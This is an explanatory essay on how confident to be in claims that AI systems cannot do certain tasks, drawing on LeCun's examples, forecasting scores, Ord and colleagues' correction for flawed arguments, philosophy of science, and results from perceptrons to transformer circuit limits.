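# How confident to be in claims about the limits of AI when no one knows how the systems work

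## What a claim about the limits of AI says, and what calibration means

A limit claim is a statement that an AI system, or a general way of building AI, cannot do something, either now or ever. People make such claims even though nobody can yet explain in detail how these systems work. How confident we should be in a limit claim depends on exactly what it rules out, and many of the best-known ones are unclear about this.

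In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and a winner of the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, made a claim about the limits of AI in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*. He said it is obvious to anyone that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object will move too. LeCun believed that no text explains this, so a machine that learns only from text could not learn it, however powerful it was. He said that even a "GPT 5000", a distant descendant of OpenAI's GPT language models, was "never gonna learn about this".

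### Four claims in one sentence

A listener could take LeCun's sentence in at least four ways:

- The text-trained systems of January 2022 get the table wrong.
- Systems of this kind will go on getting it wrong however far anyone scales them up with more text, larger networks and more computing power.
- No extension of the technique will help. An extension keeps the core and adds something, such as another kind of training, room to work a problem out, or tools.
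- No machine of any kind could get it right.

LeCun clearly meant the claim about scaling. He rejects the claim about all machines. In the same interview he gave "an unqualified yes" when asked whether computers could match people in every domain, and he said much the same four years later (LeCun and Manyika 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). His position on extensions is less clear. He told Manyika that some systems now generate many candidate answers and use a separate network to pick the best, and he called these systems "no longer pure LLMs" (large language models). By that definition, a success by such a system doesn't refute his claim about language models, though someone who considers the added network an ordinary extension will think it does.

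For any one task, each claim on the list implies those above it. For example, if no machine can do the task, then no extended language model can. The probabilities can therefore only fall as one reads down the list. Suppose someone is 95% sure that today's system fails, 60% sure that scaling won't help if today's system fails, and 50% sure that no extension will help if scaling doesn't. That person should give the claim about extensions a probability of about 28% (0.95 × 0.6 × 0.5), and the claim about all machines a lower one.

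Stronger claims need more evidence. A test is enough to show that a system fails now. Two cognitive scientists reported such a test in The Conversation. They asked GPT-3 to make everyday physical choices, such as whether rocks or a map would be better for fanning coals, and it did significantly worse than people. The claim about scaling concerns systems that nobody has built, so it needs a trend or an argument as well. LeCun had an argument, with two premises that one could doubt: that no text states the fact about tables, and that a system could not infer it from what texts do state.

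A claim that rules out every extension has to cover changes that nobody has tried yet, and it can fail when someone tries one. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2025) recalls that people said language models had reached a plateau at the level of GPT-4, and that a new kind of training produced better ones within six months. People already know what happens to the object on the table, so anyone defending the claim about all machines would have to show that brains do something here that no machine could.

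### How a large language model is made

Whether something counts as an extension depends on what the core is. Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, complained that the field had no working definition of a large language model and offered one. Under their definition, a large language model models text and can generate it, it has learned from a large body of text (they suggest at least a billion tokens for English, where a token is a word or a piece of one), and people can apply what it has learned to other tasks.

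A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Most current models use a design called the transformer, in which the calculation for each token draws on the tokens before it.

Training starts from random parameters. A program feeds the network some text, looks up the probability p that the network gave to the token that came next, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces −log p. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. To generate text, the program picks a token at random, weighted by the network's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

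This first stage is called pretraining, and others usually follow it. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a small and unusual case from end to end. The researchers pretrained a network of 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They then trained it on questions and answers from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias so that it could hold a conversation. After that, they had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge its replies, and adjusted the network towards the ones judged better. Its average score for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of five.

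Learning from marks like these is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. People can score the attempts, but as LeCun pointed out to Manyika, a computer can check the output if it is a program or a mathematical proof. Carlini describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek made its model r1 by giving an existing model hard problems and training it to do more of whatever it had done when it got the answer right.

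Models trained like this write out their reasoning before they answer. The network runs once for each token and does a limited amount of calculation in each run. Each token becomes input for the next run, so writing out more reasoning allows more calculation. This matters when reading claims about limits. For example, *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (November 2026) states that a language model has no mechanism for planning or backtracking "within a single forward pass", meaning one run. Even if that is right, a model that writes a thousand tokens of reasoning has run a thousand times, and it can correct earlier mistakes in later runs.

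### What is known and what is not

The developers of a model know its architecture, training objective and training data, though they often keep the data to themselves. They can also read every parameter. But they mostly cannot say which procedures those parameters carry out, because nobody wrote the procedures, which developed during training. Researchers who study the insides of models have worked out only some of them.

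Knowing that a language model was trained to predict words is not enough to conclude that all it has is statistics about words. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* draws that kind of conclusion when it states that the parameters encode correlations between tokens and no causal model of the physical world. An experiment by Li and colleagues, discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), gives a reason to distrust the inference. They trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and at its best it continued a game with a legal move 99.99% of the time. When they retrained it with a quarter of the possible games missing from the data and tested it on the full range, it still managed 99.98%, which a table of memorised positions could not have done. The training objective, next-move prediction, therefore did not settle what kind of procedure the network would learn.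 Othello is a tiny world with strict rules, so the result doesn't show that a language model has a good model of physics. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) recommends asking which level of description any claim about these systems invokes, which helps here by separating the training objective from the procedure the network learned.

Other results do look like the product of word statistics. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, though the cipher was equally easy in both cases.

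The cipher result is a demonstrated limit, a failure observed when a particular system was tested in a particular way. Its weakness is that the system might have done better with better elicitation, meaning more effort to get its best performance through prompts, tools, working space or further training. A theoretical limit is derived, by proof or argument, from stated assumptions about a system or technique. LeCun's table is an informal example. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) has a formal one, a theorem that every computable language model gives a false answer to some query. The proof assumes that there is a true answer, defined independently of the models. A theoretical limit can apply to systems that do not exist yet, which no test can do, but it holds only where its assumptions do, and the argument may contain a mistake.

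### What a claim needs before anyone can score it

LeCun's sentence has a vivid example but no test question, no date and no list of what the system may have, so it is unclear whether later models refuted it. *Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (2025) includes a question close to his example. Someone puts an ice cube in a glass of water, puts the glass in a black box, carries the box to the living room, pours the contents of the glass on the floor, and takes the box with the glass in it to the kitchen. Where is the ice cube? GPT-4 placed it on the living-room floor and added that in twenty minutes it would probably have melted. That is a sensible answer about objects that move with their containers. But OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 on human ratings, and the model could take images as input, so LeCun could reply that he was talking about text alone, or that the model had matched a pattern without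 understanding anything. His more recent remark about language models, common sense and planning in *AI for the Real World*, that "they're just never going to get there", leaves out the same details.

An online essay, *The Extrapolation Problem*, comes closer. It predicts that no GPT model would produce the schematics for a transistor from training data of 1930 or earlier, even if given the correct values of the physical constants. The prediction names a task and restricts the data, but it has no deadline. The essay says GPT would be "forever incapable" of the work, so events could prove the prediction wrong but never prove it right. The essay is also vague about which extensions are permitted. In the comments, one reader took it to be about "today's methods" and another about what neural networks can ever do.

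Somebody could begin to run that test with talkie. It is nowhere near passing. After seeing examples, the only correct programs it writes are one-liners or small changes to those examples. If a successor did draw a transistor, people would dispute the result, because some later text slipped past talkie's filters, including text about the United Nations, and a judge from 2026 shaped its conversation. Anyone making a claim about the limits of AI has to say beforehand whether these influences are allowed.

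The sceptic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage made their disagreement about the limits of AI specific enough to settle in a bet dated 30 December 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. The terms allow some tailoring to each task and suggest a budget of about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks. A panel of judges will decide the winner, though they will still have plenty to argue about.

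### Calibration and two ways to score it

Calibration is the match between the probabilities someone states and how often the events happen. About one in five of the things a well-calibrated person calls 20% likely come true. A single event can't show whether someone is calibrated, but the forecast for it can be scored, and scores can be added across many events.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The logarithmic score used here is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is better for both scores. Pretraining adjusts a language model to lower its logarithmic score, with the next token as the event.

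Suppose two people forecast whether an AI system will do some task by a fixed date. One is nearly sure it can't and says 2%, while the other says 20%.

| | Brier, 2% | Brier, 20% | Logarithmic, 2% | Logarithmic, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system does the task | 0.960 | 0.640 | 3.91 | 1.61 |
| The system does not | 0.0004 | 0.040 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

One forecaster gives an AI system a 2% chance of succeeding at a task, and another gives it 20%. If the system fails, the first forecaster scores slightly better. If it succeeds, both score badly, but the first scores much worse. The extra confidence therefore improves the score only if successes are rare. Over fifty such forecasts with one success, the forecaster who always says 2% has an average Brier score of 0.02 (lower is better), against 0.05 for the one who always says 20%. With ten successes, the averages are 0.19 and 0.16, so the forecaster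 who says 20% does better.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when someone gives a 0% chance to something that then happens. The Brier score for that forecast is 1, the worst possible, but better forecasts later can still improve the forecaster's average. The logarithmic score is infinite, so the average stays infinite however good the later forecasts are. Under either rule, forecasters who overstate or understate their confidence get a worse expected score than they would by stating the probability they really believe.

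The scoring treats optimists and pessimists alike. A person who gives 98% to a success that never comes scores exactly as badly as one who gives 2% to a success that does. Carlini quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who in the 1970s confidently promised a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, and was wrong. In the bet, Brundage takes the bolder position. He put up $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, which are fair odds only for someone at least 91% sure of winning. Marcus could accept those odds even if he thought AI quite likely to pass, and the two ask readers not to infer his beliefs from them. In an early forecast for *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, 54 forecasters together gave Brundage a 17% chance. If AI does eight of the ten tasks in time, a forecast of 91% will have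 a Brier score of about 0.01 and the Metaculus forecast 0.69. If it falls short, the scores will be about 0.83 and 0.03.

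## How much an argument for a limit should count when it may be wrong

LeCun argued that a machine could never learn from text that an object on a table moves when the table is pushed. Someone who accepts his argument might put the chance of a text-trained system ever learning this at 1%. But that number assumes the argument is right, and a forecast also has to allow for the chance that it is wrong.

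Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out how to do it. They were writing about catastrophes that experts had calculated to be extremely unlikely, but the method fits any confident argument. Let X be the event, and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the chance of the event if the argument is sound, and it is the only number the argument supplies. P(A) is the trust one places in the argument. P(X|not A), the fallback, is the chance of the event if the argument is unsound. The formula follows from the axioms of probability, so people can disagree only about the values to put into it.

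Suppose a report puts the risk of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, with perhaps a one in a thousand chance of a hidden flaw, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. The risk would still be about one in a million if the report had called the catastrophe impossible. The same reasoning applies to an argument that a task is impossible for AI.

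One in a thousand is a low estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in top journals get. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws is higher than the retraction rate.

### The collider case

Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory might create a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the Earth into more of the same. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all over the universe, without visible disaster. One influential version of this argument put the risk below two in a billion per year of running. If each of its roughly 30 steps had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about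 0.3%, over a million times the risk the physicists had calculated.

The argument did turn out to have a flaw. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because anyone around to check will find that their own planet survived. Their corrected estimate of the risk was lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion held up even though the original argument had not established it.

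Some people worried that the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, would produce dangerous black holes. The physicists Giddings and Mangano answered with three arguments, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail. First, several theories imply that any such black holes would decay at once. Second, if they did not decay, they would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones. Third, if they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

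Ord and colleagues admired this but still thought it insufficient. They supposed that people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and that only one argument in 10,000 of this quality contains a serious error. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the risk would be acceptable only if the chance of disaster given an error were below 0.15%, and they saw no basis for assigning that chance any particular value. Mangano was far more confident. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), he spoke at Oxford of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can trust a calculation enough to believe a probability that small, even if the calculation produces it.

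Ord and colleagues also applied the method to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that one should take reports at face value. The report's risk estimate of one in a billion still rises to about one in ten million, because there is a 10% chance that they are right and the risk is one in a million.

### The same sum for an AI task

Take some task that AI cannot do today, and let X be that a system does it within five years. An argument for a limit would, if sound, leave a 1% chance of success. Trust in the argument is 80%. If the argument fails, the chance of success is 30%. Then:

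0.01 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.008 + 0.060 = 6.8%

The fallback contributes 6.0 of the 6.8 points, so making the argument's conclusion more extreme barely changes the answer. Even if a sound argument left no chance at all, the answer would still be 6.0%. The answer depends mostly on the trust in the argument and the fallback, as the table shows for an argument that would leave a 1% chance if sound.

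| Trust in the argument | Fallback 5% | Fallback 30% | Fallback 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0% | 15.5% | 30.5% |
| 80% | 1.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| 95% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| 99% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

A forecast of 2% with a fallback of 30% requires about 97% confidence in the argument, which is high for an informal argument. Someone who is 90% sure of each of LeCun's two premises about the table, and whose doubts about them are independent, should be 81% confident in his whole argument.

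Ord and colleagues note that the correction matters mainly for extreme estimates. If a sound argument left a 25% chance of success, the same trust and fallback would give 26%. They add that the correction is usually tiny in absolute terms, so it is worth making only when the stakes are enormous. That is right for collider physics, where trust in the argument is very high. But the correction raises a forecast from 1% to nearly 7% when the argument is trusted at 80%, which is enough to matter even to somebody deciding whether to learn a trade.

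A second argument for the same limit helps if it is independent of the first. If each deserves 80% trust and either alone would establish the limit, the chance that both fail is 4%, and the forecast drops from 6.8% to about 2.2%. But arguments about AI often share an assumption. Two otherwise different arguments that both assume a language model answers in a single run will fail together when it writes out its reasoning. Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the background theory, in the model of the particular case, and in the calculation. This would be an error in the model of the case, so rechecking the algebra would not find it.

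The hardest number to estimate is the fallback, which is the probability one would give to AI succeeding after learning that the argument for a limit was bad. It has to be based on other evidence, such as trends or how similar claims have turned out. It should not automatically be high, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion, and a project can fail for reasons the argument doesn't cover.

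### When nobody can see how to do it

A common argument for a limit is only that nobody can see how to extend the technique to the task. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi recently used a version of it against the claim that machines smarter than people are likely by 2030. She argued that nobody can say exactly which operations a machine would have to carry out to build something smarter than us, because otherwise somebody would have built it already. She concluded that there was "no rational basis" for concern. Häggström (2026) replies in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* that this argument is not specific to AI. It would also rule out concern about any other technology that does not exist yet, and even forecasts of economic growth, which depend on future inventions.

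That is a good reply to someone who treats the missing route as decisive. It leaves open whether a missing route is some evidence, and the best analysis of that question comes from the philosophy of physics. String theorists have long put trust in a theory they cannot test, partly because a great deal of searching has turned up no rival. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, asked whether an unsuccessful search of this kind can confirm a theory, in the sense of raising the probability that its predictions are right. They proved that it can, under these conditions:

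- Once one knows how many alternatives exist, the failure to find one carries no further information about whether the theory is right.
- The number of alternatives is independent of how hard the problem is for the scientists working on it.
- More alternatives never make a failed search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
- More alternatives never make it more likely that the theory is right.
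- For at least two possible numbers of alternatives, the smaller one makes both a failed search and a correct theory strictly more likely.

The proof also assumes that we are not certain there are infinitely many alternatives. It works because a shortage of alternatives would explain the failed search and also favour the theory, so a failed search raises the probability of a shortage and therefore of the theory.

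For a limit claim, the theory becomes "nobody will extend the technique to this task", and its rivals become workable routes to the task. The conditions are still plausible, though there is some doubt that the number of routes is independent of the task's difficulty, since a task with few routes may well be a hard one. So when a serious search fails to find a route, that counts in favour of a limit.

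A failed search for a route is weaker evidence of a limit when the difficulty of the problem could also explain the failure. Suppose there is a 20% chance that no route exists, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. When a route exists, researchers miss it 20% of the time if the problem is easy and 90% of the time if it is hard. After a failed search, the probability that no route exists rises from 20% to 31%, and the probability that the problem is hard rises from 50% to 72%. We learn something about the limit, but more about how difficult the problem is for current researchers. Dawid and colleagues see this as the main weakness of the argument. They say that anyone using it has to show that the failure supports the theory more than it supports the idea that the problem is too hard for current science, and that this is difficult to show in general.

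How much a failed search should count also depends on how thorough it was. If researchers had a 95% chance of missing a route that existed, their failure raises the probability that none exists only from 20% to 21%. Not knowing how the system works matters most here. An engineer who understands an engine can list the parts that could be changed and say which changes people have tried. Nobody has such a list for a trained network, so nobody can say what share of the possible extensions a search has covered or how much weight to give its failure.

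Philosophers have argued about whether the effect is ever big enough to matter. Tushar Menon's *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (2018) objects that the formal argument cannot do what its inventors intended. Dawid's *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* (2021) answers that the prior beliefs the argument needs are plausible in a successful research field. An earlier defence, *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017), concedes that the argument cannot be shown to have significant force without a track record of earlier theories that also seemed to have no alternatives and went on to make correct predictions.

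That requirement is a problem for the AI sceptic, because the relevant record is how earlier claims that a technique could go no further turned out, and Carlini thinks it is poor. He says that researchers have repeatedly named things language models could never do and been wrong within a few years, sometimes because an existing model could already do them. He offers this as an insider's impression, without a count, so it should lower one's trust in the next such claim without settling whether that claim is true.

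### Routes nobody has thought of

Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science, draws a more pessimistic lesson from failed searches. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he holds that scientists have repeatedly believed the only well-supported theory they could think of, when nobody had yet thought of other theories that fit the same evidence equally well. The evidence for Aristotle's mechanics also supported Descartes's, and the evidence for Descartes's also supported Newton's. Stanford infers that today's best theories probably also have alternatives that nobody has thought of.

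The philosopher Philip Kitcher responds to worries about possible rivals to a theory by saying "give us a rival explanation", and then we will see whether it threatens our confidence. This demand is reasonable when the theory has passed many tests. Someone defending a limit on AI might similarly ask to see an extension that overcomes the limit before reconsidering. But a claim that no extension will ever work also covers extensions no one has thought of yet, so its defender needs some reason to think those will fail too.

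Critics have also attacked Stanford's use of history. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2019) denies that the record gives evidence of unconceived alternatives in particular domains of science, but it still requires anyone who believes current theories to provide evidence that there are probably none. Rowbottom, in *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, reaches a similar conclusion without induction from history. Judging how well evidence supports a theory requires judging how likely the evidence would be if the theory were false, and that depends on alternatives nobody has listed. Rowbottom quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who called this question "utterly intractable" because answering it would mean predicting the future of science. The fallback in Ord and colleagues' formula, the chance of success if an argument fails, is a different quantity but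 has the same problem, because knowing it would require knowing something about methods that do not exist yet.

Rowbottom extends the point from theories to models, methods and instruments. Newton's laws were public for over a century before anyone knew how much they could predict, because physicists still had to invent the models and reformulations needed to apply them. Mathematicians struggled with Laplace's equations for the tides until computers were powerful enough to solve them realistically. Neural networks are similar in that their developers can write down the design and the training rule completely and still not know what people will eventually get the networks to do.

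A strong argument for a limit needs an explanation that applies to every member of a class, including the untried ones. Carlini compares AI research to trying to reach the Moon. A tower gets closer and a hot-air balloon closer still, but physical law explains why no tower or balloon will get there, including those nobody has designed. He knows of no such law for language models. He says people instead propose lines they think the models won't cross, and that these lines are assumptions.

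Sometimes the class an argument covers is too narrow to support its conclusion. In the dispute over string theory, *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016) objects that any theory, right or wrong, "has 'no alternatives' under suitable assumptions", and the assumptions may be false. A critic of AI can likewise define a technique so narrowly that any addition makes it a different technique. The technique then can't be extended, but only by definition, which doesn't help an employer judge whether a machine will do a certain job.

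### Why not seeing a route says little about distance

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued that people who cannot see how to build a technology usually cannot tell whether it is two years away or fifty. Two years before he flew, for instance, Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years off. If researchers are about as likely to say "I don't see how to do it" in either case, their saying it barely changes the odds between the two.

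Yudkowsky gave two reasons to expect this. A breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, and most commentators know less. Researchers also judge how far off a breakthrough is by how hard the work feels with current tools, although it will be done with later ones. He asked on Twitter how long it took before one graduate student could match, in a week, what had been the best neural network results. The most common answer was five years, which sounded right to him, though he did not know the respondents' credentials.

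Yudkowsky overstates things a little. Researchers close to a solution often have part of one, so a field in which nobody has even a partial route is probably further from success on average. His argument also gives no reason to expect success soon. If an observation is equally likely whether success is near or far, it shouldn't change what one already believed, which for many technologies will be "probably not this decade". Yudkowsky accepted that people had also said "decades away" when it was true.

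At a conference, a panel of prominent AI researchers had mostly agreed that human-level AI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive accomplishment that they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them offered answers. One was a robot that puts away clean dishes without breaking any. The other was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader resolves by common sense. The best systems then scored between 50 and 60%. Within months a new result reached about 70%, so the prediction still held, but by a smaller margin.

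Yudkowsky took the silence to mean that the panel had no model of progress behind their confidence. He reasoned that anyone who can say what will be impossible after ten years of research should easily be able to name weaker things that will be impossible after two. But someone can be confident that no person will walk on Mars within two years without being able to name the least impressive feat of spaceflight that won't happen in that time. It is harder to find the limit of what is possible than to name something well beyond it. The panellists may also have stayed silent just because they didn't want to be quoted.

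The challenge is still useful because an answer to it can soon be shown to be wrong. A researcher who says "no machine will pass this test by next December" lets others check the theory behind the prediction. Someone who can only predict limits twenty years away hasn't had their theory tested, and should trust it less.

### Wide margins, and a demand for reasons

Carlini reaches a similar conclusion from his own mistakes. Until about 2021 he regarded language models as toys. He thought training on next-word prediction would not produce text that stayed coherent for more than a few paragraphs, and he was fairly certain it would not lead a model to build an internal picture of the world. By March 2025 he was using the models in his work and was willing to consider two very different futures. In one, language models would do most economically useful mental work better than human experts within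 three to five years. In the other, they would get cheaper and somewhat better but not change fundamentally. He thought neither was likely, but that it would be a mistake to rule out either.

He does expect something fundamental to stop the growth eventually, but he has "no earthly idea what that limitation will be". He advises people who think they know to commit to a specific limit in advance, and to change their minds if a model passes it. He also offered to write a paper with anyone who could list tasks that people find trivial and who was confident that no model could do them in the near future. He put the chance of the models winning within a year or two at about 70%.

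A sceptic who accepts Carlini's guess of 70% can't also think the arguments behind such lists are strong. Suppose again that a sound argument would leave a 1% chance of success. Even if success were certain whenever the argument failed, a 70% chance of success would mean the argument had at most about a 30% chance of being sound.

Progress can also stop for reasons that aren't technical. Carlini recalls that NASA put people on the Moon within about a decade of its founding, and that someone watching in the 1960s could reasonably have expected a lunar base to follow. Funding then fell, and nobody went back for fifty years, although rockets had not reached a limit. A forecaster who rejects every argument that language models must stall should still allow for a shortage of money, data or interest, which is one reason to keep the fallback well below 100%.

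Wide margins can become an excuse for giving every startling claim a probability of a few per cent. David Thorstad, a philosopher who criticises longtermism (the view that the far future should dominate our priorities), objects to this habit in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025). He criticises giving a dramatic hypothesis about the future a "nontrivial" probability, such as 1%, without new evidence, and then drawing large conclusions from it. He invents a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas songs for ever, and says he would give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Countless hypotheses of this kind exclude one another, so most of them must have tiny probabilities. A hypothesis that combines several bold claims starts with an even lower probability.

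Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of the philosophers Thorstad criticises, replied that he had been explaining how expected value works and had used 1% as an illustration. He added that the hypothesis he had in mind, that humanity is passing through a short period of unusual danger, is far more credible than the carols. Thorstad would agree that they should argue about credibility, and his demand for reasons also applies to the 30% fallback in the AI example. The possibility that the argument is wrong is a reason to use a fallback, but not a reason to set it at 30%.

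But Thorstad's case for tiny defaults doesn't transfer to an ordinary AI task. The carols are like one ticket in an enormous lottery. Whether a system will translate a certain dead language by 2030 is a yes-or-no question, and a system that succeeds could also succeed at thousands of other tasks. The default should come from how often systems have succeeded at tasks of similar difficulty. His objection has more force against long scenarios, in which a system has to do one thing by a certain year, then a second thing because of it, and then transform the economy.

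Williams (2026) discusses those scenarios in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. In them, AI soon automates its own development, this quickly produces systems far beyond any human, and the world changes radically very soon afterwards. One of his general reasons for doubt is what he calls default scepticism. He argues that crazy things rarely happen and extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, so one should give a low probability to the largest and fastest transformation in human history before looking at the details.

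Williams is broadly sympathetic to this scepticism, but he knows of no conclusive argument for it and thinks sceptics must therefore allow that the enthusiasts could be right. He notes that the length of software task that leading systems can complete with a 50% success rate has been doubling every three to four months since 2024. He thinks the sceptical arguments show at most that the enthusiasts are wrong about speed and scale. A responsible sceptic doesn't dismiss current systems as fancy autocomplete or confidently predict that the underlying technique will soon stop yielding progress.

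Default scepticism does little to support the claim that a technique has reached its limit. It is a reason to doubt sudden, sweeping change, but it gives little reason to doubt that improvement which has gone on for several years will continue for another. It also applies to the claim that no extension of the technique will ever work, which is itself fairly extraordinary.

### Confident claims of success

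Ord and colleagues note that their correction works in both directions, so doubt about an argument lowers very high estimates as well as raising very low ones. If an optimist's argument would, if sound, make success 99% likely, then 80% trust in it and the same 30% fallback give a forecast of 85.2%. That is a drop of nearly 14 points, while the pessimist's estimate in the earlier example rose by about 6, from 1% to 6.8%. The optimist's estimate moves more because it is further from the 30% fallback. With a fallback of 50%, both would move by 9.8 points.

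Not knowing how AI systems work is a good reason to doubt optimists. Carlini isn't sure who has the burden of proof when someone has shown a trend across six orders of magnitude and claims it will continue for another three. He wonders whether the burden might now fall on doubters like him. But when nobody can explain a trend, it may stop without warning or continue past a supposed limit. An optimist who says "scaling will solve this by 2028" needs a reason to think this task will follow the trend, and usually can't give one based on what happens inside the network.

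Not knowing how a system works weakens the claim that no extension of it will ever do a task more than the claim that one eventually will, because the first claim covers every possible extension and nearly all of them are unexamined. A deadline changes this. The claim that nobody will succeed by next summer has to cover only what people can find, build and test in a few months, so it can be a safe bet even for someone who knows little about how the system works. A prediction of success by then requires a particular route to work on schedule, with the money to pay for it.

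Optimists can also prove their claim without a theory. If a system does a task under fair conditions, that is enough to show it can, even if nobody understands how. A sceptic needs more than a failed attempt, because the failure doesn't by itself show that the system can't do the task.

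## Impossibility proofs and the real systems they are applied to

Sceptics can sometimes cite a mathematical proof, which is stronger evidence than a failed attempt. But even a correct proof applies only to systems that meet its assumptions, and in a famous case from the history of neural networks, people read one too broadly.

### The perceptron and exclusive-or

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron in 1958 as a machine that could learn to sort patterns into two groups. In its single-layer form, it multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. A training rule adjusts the weights after each mistake. If there are weights that sort all the training examples correctly, the rule always finds such weights.

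Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, in their book *Perceptrons* (1969), asked when they exist. A small task for which they don't is exclusive-or, where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold θ. Each pair of inputs imposes one condition:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ θ.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ > θ.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ > θ.
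- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding w₁ > θ to w₂ > θ gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is at least 0, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so more data or a faster machine can't help.

Two extra units between the inputs and the output remove the problem. Unit A outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, unit B outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, and the final unit outputs 1 if A − B > 0.5.

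| Inputs | A (at least one is 1) | B (both are 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Minsky and Papert knew that networks with extra layers could compute more, but they doubted that anyone would find a good way to train them. They wrote of "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams described backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers that works out how much each weight contributed to the error. Their networks learned exclusive-or and larger tasks like it. Minsky and Papert answered in a 1988 edition of their book that success on small problems might not carry over to large ones. It did carry over, and today's large language models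 have many layers and learn by backpropagation.

The theorem is still true. A reader in 1969 could have been certain of it but should have been much less sure about multilayer networks, for which the book offered only what Minsky and Papert themselves labelled an intuition.

### What a transformer can do in one pass

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a modern counterpart in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), showing that a transformer that must answer in a single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC0.

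TC0 is the set of problems that a certain kind of circuit can solve. A circuit is a network of simple gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates between input and output. For TC0, the depth must stay the same however long the input gets, and the number of gates can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Each gate computes AND, OR or NOT, or checks whether most of its inputs are 1. A majority gate, the last of these, is a perceptron with equal weights, so TC0 is roughly what a fixed number of perceptron layers can do.

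A transformer fits this description because it has the same number of layers for ten tokens as for a hundred thousand, and each layer processes all the tokens in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal also assumed that the number of digits in each value inside the network grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. Each layer then corresponds to a fixed depth of gates.

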